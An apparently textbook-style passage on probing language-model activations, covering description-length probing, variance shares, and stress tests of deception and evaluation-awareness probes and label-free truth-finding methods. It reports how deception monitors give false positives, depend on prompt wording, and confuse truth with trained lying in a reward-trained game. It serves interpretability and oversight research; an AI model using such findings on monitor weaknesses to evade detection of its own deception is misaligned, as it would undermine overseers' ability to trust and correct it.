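Accuracy also doesn't measure how much effort the probe needed to reach it. Voita and Titov measure this in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) by treating the labels as a message. The sender has the activations and the labels, the receiver has only the activations, and the score is the number of bits needed to send the labels. Without a probe, sending 1,000 two-valued labels takes 1,000 bits. With a probe that assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, so a confident correct prediction takes almost no bits and a confident mistake takes many.

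In the online version of the method, the sender transmits the first batch of labels uncompressed. The sender and receiver then train the same probe on that batch, use it to encode the next batch in fewer bits, and retrain on everything sent so far. Suppose the first 100 labels take 1 bit each, the next 100 take 0.5, the next 200 take 0.3 and the last 600 take 0.1. The total is 270 bits. Labels assigned by coin flip would take about 1,000 bits or more, because no probe can predict the next batch.

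At ELMo's lowest layer, this measure correctly ranked the real tags above Hewitt and Liang's random ones, while accuracy usually did not. A probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the random tags took 302,000 bits to send and the real ones 173,000. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs at this layer. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but the code for the real tags was shorter in all ten.

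Description length is also more closely related to the variance share than accuracy is. In the earlier example with equal noise in 4,096 directions, a probe trained on 50 prompts per group was about 90% accurate for a concept with a share of 0.22%. A probe trained on as many prompts would be nearly perfect for a concept with a share of 2.4%, so that concept has a shorter code. But noise along the concept's own direction affects the code far more than noise in other directions, so description length can't replace the share.

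A probe that passes all of these checks shows that a concept can be decoded, but the concept may not dominate the variation in the representations. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), linear probes for deception reached an AUROC of at least 0.999 in models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes that used only the first principal component reached 0.61 to 0.80, and probes needed five components to exceed 0.90 in every model. The paper concludes that the deception signal is multidimensional, though a single direction spread across several components could produce the same numbers. In either case, the results show that the first component is a poor substitute for deception.

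### Stress tests of deception probes

Held-out data usually come from the same sources as the training data, so the concept still tends to occur with the same other features. Devbunova separated evaluation from format by crossing the two in the prompts. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the intent to deceive from false statements, role-play and other things that often accompany it.

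Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained two linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to detect deception. One was trained on facts paired with instructions to be honest or dishonest, and the other on role-play in which a character had a reason to lie. A later study tested both probes on false or deceptive-sounding text that the model produced without trying to mislead anyone, so every detection was a false positive.

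| Test | What the model did | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | finished a factual sentence with obvious irony | 87–100% |
| Wrong answers only | gave a false ending in a game that called for one | 87–100% |
| Recital | repeated a character's lie as an actor in rehearsal | 87–100% |
| Medieval peasant | finished a fact as a 14th-century farmer would | 4% (instruction probe), 96% (role-play probe) |
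| Alien | finished a fact as a visitor from another planet | below 36% |
| Paraphrase, translation | reworded or translated a character's lie | below 36% |

In the recital test, the actor's line repeated the original lie word for word, and both probes classified it as deception even though the situation had changed. The peasant test shows that two probes with the same name can disagree almost completely about the same text.

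The lower rates are less reassuring than they look. In the published example of the alien test, the visitor correctly names Russia as the largest country, so some of those answers were true. In the paraphrase example, the model surrounds the lie with neutral remarks about its rewording, which would dilute a score averaged over the whole response.

The instruction probe was trained on statements with the last five tokens removed, but Gupta and colleagues applied it to complete responses, which may have raised the false positive rate. They also limit their conclusion to these probes. Even so, the results are strong evidence that these scores do not measure intent to deceive. If such a score explained much of the variance in ordinary chat, the cause might be jokes and fiction.

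### When two properties always coincide

A stress test is possible only if someone has thought of the companion property and can find inputs without it. Sometimes two properties match in every training example. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing and studies it in a simple game. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the bit and a rival the opposite.

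With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. A truth probe trained only on ally trials therefore has the same inputs and labels as a probe for the prescribed answer, so the two probes are identical. Researchers cannot determine whether the probe detects truth or the prescribed answer by testing it on more ally trials.

With a rival, the two labels are always opposite. As a truth detector, the probe's AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which a trial with bit 1 scores higher than a trial with bit 0. Switching to the prescribed answer reverses every pair, so

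AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth.

After Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time, truth was still decodable from the final layer on rival trials. Probes trained on ally and rival trials together had an AUROC of 1.000 for truth. On the same activations, truth probes trained only on ally trials averaged 0.006 over three training runs, but they scored 0.994 as detectors of the prescribed answer. Their low score for truth therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide it. The mixed training sets were about twice as large, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating truth from the prescribed answer in the training labels.

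The labels alone do not determine which property an ally-trained probe tracks. Two other reward-trained models gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and their ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth.

Retraining a probe for each condition can also make differences between the probes look like a large effect of the prompt on the representation. Jayabahu prompted Llama-3.1-8B with 14 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals. Probes retrained for each version had truth AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. A single probe, trained on a further version and never retrained, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. For one version, both probes were perfect on ally trials, but on rival trials the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986.

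The game is artificial, with one-character answers and a secret bit stated in the prompt, so a probe might only read a copy of the prompt. Jayabahu partly addressed this with a version in which the model had to infer the bit from a comparison. In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and later reached 1.000, which makes simple copying unlikely. But none of the models lied reliably in that version. The argument about labels applies to any training set in which two properties coincide, so it doesn't depend on these details.

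Perfect aliasing is the extreme case of the overlap that variance partitioning measures, since neither label has a unique share of the variance. The invented data set has a milder form, because context and format match in 800 of the 1,000 prompts. A probe that detected only format would be 80% accurate on context, because it would be right on the 800 matching prompts and wrong on the other 200. The researcher should therefore report accuracy on those 200 separately.

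### Finding what makes a score vary

Even a valid probe's score depends on how the researcher built the probe. Psychologists have the same problem with exams, where a pupil's mark depends on the questions and the examiner as well as the pupil. In the 1960s, Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed generalizability theory to address this problem. They called each source of variation in the measurement, such as the examiner, a facet, and estimated its variance component, the amount of variance it adds to the scores.

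In a hypothetical example, a researcher measures evaluation awareness in three models, using three wordings of the training prompts. The total variance is now that of a single score across models and wordings, not that of activations across inputs.

| Model (invented scores) | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66 | 65 | 70 | 67 |
| B | 65 | 70 | 75 | 70 |
| C | 64 | 75 | 80 | 73 |
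| Average | 65 | 70 | 75 | 70 |

Model A has the highest score with wording 1 and the lowest with wordings 2 and 3, so model and wording interact. To measure this interaction, the researcher predicts each score by adding its row and column averages and subtracting the overall average. For model A with wording 1, the prediction is 67 + 65 − 70 = 62, and the actual score is 4 points higher. The squared differences for all the cells add up to 48. The interaction component is 12, which is 48 divided by 4, the number of differences that can vary freely in a table of this size. With only one score per cell, this component also includes random error.

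The model averages of 67, 70 and 73 have a variance of 9. This includes some interaction variance, which averaging over three wordings reduces from 12 to 12/3 = 4. The model component is therefore 9 − 4 = 5. The wording averages have a variance of 25, so the same subtraction gives a wording component of 25 − 4 = 21.

| Component | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 5 | 13% |
| Wording | 21 | 55% |
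| Model × wording, including error | 12 | 32% |

The wording component is the largest, but it does no harm in a comparison of models that all use the same wording, since it raises or lowers every score equally. The interaction can change the ranking. The generalizability coefficient measures how reliable a comparison is when the researcher averages over k wordings:

coefficient = model component / (model component + interaction component / k).

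With one wording, the coefficient is 5/17, or 0.29. Reaching 0.80, a conventional standard, takes ten wordings. If the researcher is reporting one model's level of awareness instead of comparing models, the wording component also counts as error, and the coefficient for a single wording falls to 5/38, or 0.13.

### Thirty-six wordings of one probe

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, August 2026) applied this method to real evaluation-awareness probes. The standard probe is the difference between the average activation on prompts that announce an evaluation and the average on prompts that describe ordinary use. The researcher uses it to score 400 labelled test items at every layer and reports the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5. Studies have compared this number across models and related it to model size.

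Noël wrote six ways to announce an evaluation and six ways to describe deployment. One announcement described a trial monitored by human supervisors, and one deployment text described the model as partway through a job for a user. Pairing each announcement with each deployment description gave 36 combinations, all placed around the same task text. The main analysis used four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

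The wording determined whether awareness appeared to rise or fall with model size. The correlation between the score and the logarithm of size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 and was positive for 21 wordings and negative for 15. Changing the deployment text while keeping the same supervised-trial announcement moved the correlation from +0.94 to −0.82. Chaudhary and colleagues reported a positive relationship and Manek a negative one, both within this range.

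Correlations over four models could easily be noise, so Noël split the test items in half and calculated the trends in each half. The trends for the 36 wordings correlated at 0.78 between halves, so they were mostly reproducible effects of the wording.

Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the score. The generalizability coefficient for one wording was 0.018. Using an unlimited number of test items would raise it only to 0.021, while using an unlimited number of wordings would raise it to 0.541, because the interaction between model and wording was 13.4 times as large as the interaction between model and test item.

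Published descriptions of the method also leave several choices open, including which layers to search, which tokens to leave out of the average, whether to shorten long prompts, and how to encode line breaks. Noël wrote 12 versions consistent with these descriptions and added the version as another facet. The version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component in that analysis. The model's 0.8% comes from a separate analysis with a different total variance.

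The probe's direction also depended on the wording. Across ten models from four families, two directions computed from the same wording but separate halves of the task texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.9995. For two different wordings, the average was 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Only 27.3% of the variance in the directions was shared by all wordings. Another 39.9% was specific to the evaluation text and 31.5% to the deployment text.

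These figures are consistent. Two wordings that share no text should have a cosine of about 0.27, and the 29% of pairs that share one text should have a higher cosine, which raises the average to about 0.37. A cosine of 0.27 is far above what unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions would have, so the wordings do have something in common, but each direction consists mostly of features of its own two texts.

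The test items also differed in format. Most of the evaluation items were multiple-choice questions, while the deployment items were real user requests, so a classifier that used only word counts separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël also built meaningless directions from Manek's data by randomly flipping the sign of each item's contribution, and their scores averaged 70% to 116% of the published values. Manek's released notebook contains two prompt formats. Three of the four models scored clearly above the meaningless directions under one format, but none did under both.

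The size of the model's share depends on which models and wordings are compared. Four models from one family may actually differ little in evaluation awareness, and if so, a small share is correct. Noël also deliberately chose varied wordings. Repeating the analysis on other families gave larger but still modest shares.

| Models | Number of sizes | Model's share of score variance | Correlation with size, lowest to highest |
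|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | 0.8% | −0.99 to +0.94 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | 3.2% | −0.62 to +1.00 |
| Qwen3, reasoning format | 6 | 2.3% | −0.65 to +0.98 |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | 13.1% | −0.84 to +1.00 |

The exact 0.8% is therefore weak evidence about language models in general. The evidence against comparing models on a single wording is much stronger, because the interaction between model and wording exceeded the model's own component in every row. Noël estimates that a sound comparison needs about nine wordings if models differ as much as published scores suggest, and ten for OLMo-2 based on its measured differences. Noël does not claim that models fail to represent evaluation, and these results do not show it.

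### Deception probes and their system prompts

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (February 2026), Natarajan, Jain and colleagues reported a similar result for deception and interpreted it more favourably. They trained 2,000 probes by comparing activations on the same factual statements after a system prompt asking for honesty and after one asking for dishonesty. They varied the system prompts, training statements, layers and choice of tokens, and scored all the probes on the same examples.

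| Source of variance in probe performance | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Choice of tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Natarajan and colleagues argue that the system prompts matter so much because they determine which kind of deceptive intent the probe detects. Asking for white lies produces a different intention from asking for invented sources, whereas switching the facts from whales to history changes only the content. If so, most of the variance reflects real differences between kinds of deception, and developers should match the probe to the kind they are worried about.

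Some of their results support this. They wrote prompts for 16 types of deception and a synthetic test for each type. The probe built from the matching prompt ranked in the top three on 8 of the 16 tests, compared with about three expected by chance if only those 16 probes competed. It beat a general-purpose probe on 12 tests. The probe that did best on half of a data set's examples also did best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, so noise in the test examples doesn't explain the differences between prompts.

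Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies correlated at 0.84 to 0.97, so these supposedly different intentions gave nearly the same detector. Choosing the best of the 16 probes for each data set raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, but using the same data to choose and score the probes exaggerates the gain. A single probe chosen in advance reached 0.721.

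The 70.6% could reflect intent or phrasing, because changing the system prompt changes both. Natarajan and colleagues also wrote 34 pairs of prompts that phrase the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty in different ways without targeting a type of deception. If intent explains the variance, probes from these pairs should perform similarly, and most of the variance should lie between types of deception. If the 34 probes differ as much as the probes for different types do, phrasing is the better explanation. Splitting the 70.6% into variance between types and variance between phrasings would be a more direct test than any of the comparisons above.

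The small effect of the training statements also depends on how much the researchers varied them. Nearly all were short factual claims, so the experiment provides little evidence about training on conversations or on real attempts to deceive. Jayabahu adds that the researchers tested every probe on the same examples, so the 70.6% is variance in the fitted probes, not in how the model represents those examples.

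Under either interpretation, a dominance claim based on a probe may depend on the wording used to build the probe. Two directions with a cosine of 0.37 share only about 14% of their squared length, so one could lie close to the leading axis while the other is far from it. A researcher who measures how much variance a probe's score explains should repeat the measurement with probes built from several wordings and report every result. If the share is 12% with one wording and 2% with another, the 12% can't be attributed to the concept itself, only to the probe built from the first wording.

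## A worked case: is truth the main source of variation?

Some methods use no labels because they assume that the target concept already dominates the variation. The best-known of them, which Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022, looks for truth in a model's activations. It avoids labels because people cannot label statements they cannot check. Later studies seem to conflict on how much of the variance truth accounts for. One found about 60% on a single truth axis, and another found about 1%.

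### Finding truth without labels

The method starts from yes-no questions, such as whether cats are mammals.

1. Write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", so that one text in each pair is true and the other false.
2. Record the last token's activations for both texts.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector and the average "No" vector from every "No" vector. Burns and colleagues call this normalization.
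4. Look for a direction that separates the true texts from the false ones.

They gave two main ways to do the last step. The simpler one subtracts each "No" vector from its "Yes" partner and takes the first principal component of the differences. The other, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a linear probe that gives the two texts probabilities p₊ and p₋ of being true. Training minimizes the average over all questions of

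loss = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes the probe for answering 0.5 to everything.

The texts in a pair differ in their last word and in whether they are true. Suppose the last word contributes the same vector to every difference. Truth contributes a vector a, which is added when the right answer is "Yes" and subtracted when it is "No". Normalization removes the average difference, and with it the effect of the last word. If a fraction p of the questions have the answer "Yes", the variance that truth contributes to the differences is

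4p(1 − p)‖a‖².

This is largest when the answers are balanced, falls to 36% of its maximum at p = 0.9, and is zero if every answer is "Yes". In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained both methods on maths solutions that were all correct, and accuracy dropped significantly, as the formula implies. When the solutions were all incorrect, accuracy was at least as good as with a balanced set, which the formula does not explain.

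Even with balanced answers, the first component captures truth only if no other feature contributes more variance to the differences. The method therefore assumes that truth is the main source of variation in the normalized differences, though not necessarily in the activations themselves.

Burns and colleagues tested this on ten data sets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. Averaged over five models, accuracy was 70.1% for the first component, 71.2% for CCS, 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. Neither the first component nor CCS identifies which end of its direction means "true", so the researchers scored both options and kept the better one, which slightly raises the score expected from guessing. The first component was clearly related to truth, but it scored almost 14 points below logistic regression, so other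 features could account for more of the variation on some data sets.

### Distractors and opinionated characters

Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that the CCS loss does not single out truth. A probe can instead track any property that a question either has or lacks, such as mentioning an animal. It outputs 1 for the "Yes" text and 0 for the "No" text when the question has the property, and the reverse when it does not. Its loss is zero because the two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0.

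The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a linear probe can express them. A linear probe can usually express them when the training set is small, because it has more weights than there are texts to fit.

In the "Banana" and "Shed" experiment, the researchers trained CCS 50 times from different random starting weights. Many of the resulting probes identified the random word with 100% accuracy.

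In a more realistic version, each prompt to Chinchilla described Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, then gave her opinion of the review, positive or negative at random. CCS, PCA and k-means clustering all predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. An instruction-tuned model, T5-FLAN-XXL, showed a similarly clear effect only when Alice repeated the opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the methods may have detected whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the word at the end of the prompt, rather than an opinion.

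In a third experiment, the model saw examples in which Alice, who dislikes capitalism, gave wrong answers whenever a text was about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer on new texts about companies, even though she had stated no opinion about those texts. PCA and k-means remained accurate.

CCS and PCA usually behaved alike, though. In every comparison they agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain why. Let X and Y be the positions of a pair's normalized "Yes" and "No" vectors along some direction. Both average zero, so

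variance of (X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY),

where E denotes the average over pairs. The first two terms are large when the positions are far from zero, which lets a probe be confident. The last is large when X and Y have opposite signs, which makes the probe consistent. CCS therefore tends to favour directions along which the differences have high variance, just as PCA does.

### What cluster normalization repaired

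Both texts in a pair contain the same random word or opinion, but Laurito and colleagues argue that subtraction doesn't cancel its effect because features interact. Suppose the difference between "positive" and "negative" endings is g₁ in prompts with "Banana" and g₂ in prompts with "Shed". Normalization subtracts the average of g₁ and g₂ from every difference. This leaves (g₁ − g₂)/2 in the "Banana" half of the data and the opposite vector in the "Shed" half. If that vector is longer than the truth vector a and perpendicular to it, the random word contributes more variance than truth.

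To fix this, they normalize "Banana" and "Shed" prompts separately, without being told which is which. They average the two vectors in each pair, which cancels the effect of truth but keeps the effect of the random word. They then cluster the averages and normalize the "Yes" and "No" vectors within each cluster. The table gives accuracies for Mistral-7B, with ordinary normalization first and cluster normalization second.

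| Prompts | First component | CCS | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 51% → 81% | 53% → 77% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | 68% → 69% | 56% → 77% | 85% |
| True-or-false claims, plain prompt | 66% → 66% | 66% → 65% | 81% |
| True-or-false claims, "Professor Smith" prompt | 79% → 79% | 76% → 76% | 81% |

Cluster normalization largely reversed the harm from random words. In the tests with Alice's opinion, it helped CCS but hardly changed the first component. Laurito and colleagues also found that Alice's stated opinion interfered with the probes less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported, and they could not reproduce the experiment with companies.

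The last two rows contain no inserted distractor. The "Professor Smith" prompt is an instruction to read claims literally and avoid common myths. Labelled probes were 81% accurate with either prompt, so truth was equally easy to decode, but the first component was 13 points more accurate with the professor prompt. The prompt therefore seems to have changed truth's rank among the sources of variation. Cluster normalization made no difference here, and Laurito and colleagues say it does not separate a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

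In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues argued that the usual test sets make label-free methods look better than they are, because the sets contain nothing more salient than truth. They added features unrelated to correctness to maths problems for Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a character who agreed with one of the solutions lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation changed it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. On political statements, almost every method produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than factual accuracy, even with a prompt about factual accuracy. They also tested cluster normalization on some of the data, and their conclusions did not change.

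A method can also fail because the target concept is not salient. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a label-free method was no more accurate than guessing when "better" poems were defined as those that mentioned the sun.

These results are good evidence that truth often isn't the leading feature when a strong rival is present, but they don't show how far behind it is. Because the methods followed political leaning, Canavan and colleagues inferred that it is more salient, but they did not measure either feature's variance.

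### Why one study found 60% and another 1%

The 60% figure comes from Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), *Truth is Universal*, and the 1% figure from Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. Both papers used Llama models with 8 billion parameters and recorded internal representations at the last token of single statements, but they calculated different quantities.

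| | Bürger and colleagues | Poulis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 12 | 25 |
| Statements | affirmative facts on six topics | equations with one or two operations |
| Data points | 12 averages | individual equations |
| Mean subtracted | each topic's own | that of the whole set |
| Direction | first principal component | trained truth probe |
| Variance along it | about 60% | 1.01% and 0.67% |

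Bürger and colleagues subtracted each topic's mean and then averaged the true and false statements separately within each topic to isolate variation related to truth. The smallest topic had 164 statements, so each average covers about 80 or more and divides unrelated variation by at least that factor.

The 60% therefore measures how far the topics agree on a truth direction. Centring makes each topic's true and false averages exact opposites, so the 12 points amount to six difference vectors, one per topic. If these vectors have equal length and every pair has the same cosine c, the first component's share is (1 + 5c)/6. That share would be 17% if the vectors were perpendicular and 100% if they were identical. A share of 60% corresponds to a cosine of about 0.5, so the topics have a truth direction in common but also differ considerably.

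Bürger and colleagues report that, for affirmative and negated statements together, the first two components of the averages account for more than 60% of the variance between averages but only about 10% of the variance in the original activations, before this preprocessing.

The 1.01% and 0.67% come from arithmetic statements, such as "37 + 15 = 52". Poulis and colleagues measured nine sets of statements in the same way, and the factual sets gave much higher figures. The limits in the last column follow from the two columns before it.

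| Statements | Along the truth probe | Largest perpendicular direction | Angle between probe and first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| City facts, affirmative | 17.01% | 29.25% | at least 40° |
| City facts, negated | 13.62% | 8.51% | at most 39° |
| Two city facts joined by "and" | 29.30% | 18.46% | at most 39° |
| Counting, 2 cities | 3.28% | 11.63% | at least 57° |
| Counting, 5 cities | 1.12% | 42.63% | at least 80° |
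| Counting, 6 cities and 2 countries | 1.06% | 34.75% | at least 79° |
| Arithmetic, 1 operation | 1.01% | 32.56% | at least 79° |
| Arithmetic, 2 operations | 0.67% | 35.95% | at least 82° |
| Arithmetic, 3 operations | 0.49% | 28.17% | at least 82° |

Switching from arithmetic to simple city facts raises one truth direction's share of the variance from about 1% to between 14% and 29%. Most of the remaining gap comes from averaging and centring, which account for the difference between 10% and 60% in Bürger and colleagues' data. The two studies are compatible for individual factual statements. Two truth directions hold about 10% of the variance when six topics are mixed, and one holds 14% to 29% when all statements are about cities and follow one template.

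The variance along a probe can differ from the share of variance that truth explains, because it includes variation among statements with the same label and misses any effect of truth in other directions. The label could therefore explain more than 1% of the variance in the arithmetic sets. But the sum of the two figures in a set's row is an upper limit on the variance that any single direction, and so any two-valued label, can explain. The largest sum is 47.76%, so truth explains less than half the variance in all nine sets.

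### Truth or the claim without "not"

The 60% is also limited as evidence about truth because it comes only from affirmative statements. When Bürger and colleagues added negated statements, they found two directions of similar importance. One points from false to true for both kinds of statement. The other does so for affirmative statements but reverses for negated ones, so it tracks whether the statement would be true without the word "not". In affirmative statements, this property always coincides with truth, which is the aliasing problem described earlier for truth probes.

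How much variance each of these directions explains depends on the layer. Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the direction that ignores "not" explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general truth direction about 10%. At layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues studied in a closely related model, each explained about 33%. In the middle layers after that, the general direction explained the larger share.

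The direction that ignores "not" can also be the main axis of the differences within pairs. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) paired true and false statements, both affirmative and negated, in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The main axis of the differences had a cosine of 0.959 with the direction that ignores "not", and only 0.157 with the general truth direction. This result comes from one layer of a small model, but it shows that carefully pairing true and false statements doesn't guarantee that truth will be the main source of variation in their differences.

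### Open-domain statements and instructions

Most of the favourable results come from short statements with a fixed template. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, compared these with the more varied factual claims in two collections, CommonClaim and CounterFact. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, true and false statements about cities were separated in a plot of the first two principal components from about layer 14 onwards. True and false statements from CommonClaim and CounterFact overlapped completely, although linear probes could still predict the model's "True" or "False" answers to them.

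Long and colleagues attribute the overlap to differences in wording and grammar, which dominate the variance in longer and more varied sentences. Gaps in the model's knowledge may also contribute, since the model judged only about 75% of these claims correctly, compared with 97% of the simple affirmative ones.

Vicidomini's results help separate the two explanations. The table gives the AUROC of the leading axis of the differences between true and false statements, and that of a labelled probe.

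| Statement pairs | Leading axis | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of well-known facts | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| CounterFact | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| CounterFact mixed with TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 |

Both scores fall from the first row to the second, where the model could complete only 32% of a sample of the facts correctly. Between the second and third rows, the probe's score barely changes, but the leading axis's score gets much worse. Truth remains about as decodable, so the more likely cause of this drop is that no single direction suits such varied material.

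Instructions also change the probe direction. Poulis and colleagues placed "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts about cities, this made the probe directions almost perpendicular to those from the bare statements. Different wordings of the instruction gave directions similar to one another. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference, but without "Answer:" the direction was close to the one from the bare statements. The cue to answer therefore seems to matter more than the question alone.

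Long and colleagues told models to be truthful or deceptive, or gave them a neutral instruction, then compared average activations after converting them into sparse-autoencoder features. Truthful and neutral instructions gave nearly the same averages in Llama, with cosine similarities above 0.95, while deceptive instructions shifted the averages sharply between layers 10 and 16. A data set that mixes these instructions would therefore contain another source of variance to compare with truth.

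### The grade that truth meets

The table applies the three grades of dominance to these results. The first four rows cover activations for individual statements, centred but not rescaled, and the last two cover normalized differences within contrast pairs.

| Inputs | Majority | Largest named source | Leading axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| City facts, negated or joined by "and" | no | not measured | roughly |
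| City facts, affirmative | no | not measured | loosely at best |
| Arithmetic, and counting cities | no | not measured | no |
| Varied factual claims | not measured | not measured | no sign of it |
| Pairs without a strong rival feature | not measured | not measured | often |
| Pairs with a strong rival feature | not measured | not measured | often not |

"Roughly" means the probe is within 39 degrees of the first component. The line between the two group averages could be closer or further away.

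The middle column is empty because none of these studies measured the variance shares of truth and its rivals on the same activations. Bürger and colleagues' data would allow this, because they contain true and false statements, both affirmative and negated, on each of six topics. A researcher could use equal numbers of each combination and regress the original activations on truth, negation and topic together. Topic would probably explain much more of the variance than truth, since Bürger and colleagues had to subtract it before the truth directions stood out.

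## What dominance shows about what the model uses

Even if truth had been the largest source of variation in every data set, this would not have shown that the models rely on it. A direction's effect on the output depends on how much the activations vary along it and on how strongly later layers respond to that variation. In the simplest case, an output is a weighted sum of the activation entries, w · x. If the principal components v₁, v₂, … have variances λ₁, λ₂, …, then

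variance of the output = Σ λⱼ(w · vⱼ)².

A component's share of the variance depends only on the activations, but its contribution also depends on the weights. Even a component with a huge variance contributes nothing if the weights are at right angles to it.

Suppose feature A moves the activations by +3 or −3 along one direction, and feature B moves them by +1 or −1 along another. If the next layer multiplies A's movement by 1 and B's by 3, both features change that layer's output by the same amount, although A's variance is 9 and B's is 1.

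### An easy and a hard feature

Something close to this happened in the small networks that Lampinen and colleagues trained in 2024. Each network received a string of binary inputs and computed two features of it, each with a separate output. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. The networks learned to compute both without error on new inputs, and both features played the same role, each determining one output.

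In the 2025 follow-up, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last layer before the outputs, and the hard feature explained only about 5%. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters that matched the easy feature exactly. Anyone who saw only this plot would have concluded that the network computed just the easy feature.

Much of the other variation in that layer probably had no effect. The layer had 64 units but fed only two outputs, so changes along at most two directions could affect the network's answers.

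The easy feature's share also kept growing long after the network had fully learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard one. A growing share therefore doesn't show that a network is still learning the feature or relying on it more.

To check that the network used both features, Lampinen and colleagues subtracted the average activations without each feature from the average activations with it. They then pushed the activations for each test input by positive and negative multiples of this difference. Pushing along the easy feature's difference flipped the easy answer for every input and did not change the hard answers. Pushing along the hard feature's difference flipped every hard answer, and changed some easy answers only when the pushes were extremely large. The hard answers flipped after smaller pushes, as the example with A and B would predict, since a push of just over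 1 reverses B while reversing A takes more than 3.

### What changes a feature's share

Learning order explains part of the gap. When the networks learned the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. It closed only when Lampinen and colleagues also counted the variance explained by every pattern of the hard feature's four inputs, using the one-hot regression described earlier. The hard feature then explained slightly more variance than the easy one in some cases. A nonlinear feature can be computed in several ways that affect the activations differently, so its label alone captures only some of the variance involved.

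Features present in 10% of the inputs also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, though the networks learned both perfectly. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because an unbalanced feature explains less variance than a balanced one when the distance between group averages is the same.

Transformers trained to report eight features of a letter string, one after another, represented the features they reported earlier more strongly near the output. The order was random, so this was an effect of position. In transformers trained on English sentences, a noun's identity explained more of the variance near the output than whether the noun was singular or plural. This is probably because identity has more possible answers, and each answer needs its own output.

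There were exceptions. The hard feature ended up slightly ahead when the small networks used moderate dropout with Adam, a popular optimizer, but this did not happen in transformers. Among image models, plain convolutional networks favoured colour, the easiest feature, while residual networks, in which each block adds its output to its input, favoured shape, the slowest to learn. However, residual networks favoured colour and texture over shape when the images contained three objects and each label had only two values.

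Because so many influences interact, no simple correction would turn a concept's share of the variance into a measure of how much the model uses it. The experiments used small networks, artificial tasks and statistically independent features, so they can't show which concepts a language model represents too strongly.

### Where a large share has consequences

Many methods, most obviously PCA, will find the dominant feature, even though it may not be the most important one to the network. Label-free searches for truth failed because they found a stronger feature instead. Compression also favors the dominant feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only two principal components, a network's outputs for the easy feature were still perfect, but its outputs for the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. Training on more easy features pushed the hard feature into even later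 components.

Similarity scores have the same bias. In representational similarity analysis (RSA), a researcher lists the distances between a network's activations for every pair of inputs, then correlates this list with the list from another network or a brain. In the example with A and B, the squared distance between two inputs is 36 if they differ only in A and 4 if they differ only in B. If both features are balanced and independent, the squared distances would correlate at 0.99 with those of a network that represents only A, and at 0.11 with those of one that represents only B.

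The 2025 follow-up found a similar pattern in real networks. Networks trained on both the easy and hard features looked very similar to those trained only on the easy feature and very different from those trained only on the hard one. The hard-only networks didn't look particularly similar to each other either. Regression can mislead in the same way. If a language model's activations predict most of the variance in brain recordings, the match may come mainly from simple features that the model and the brain both represent strongly.

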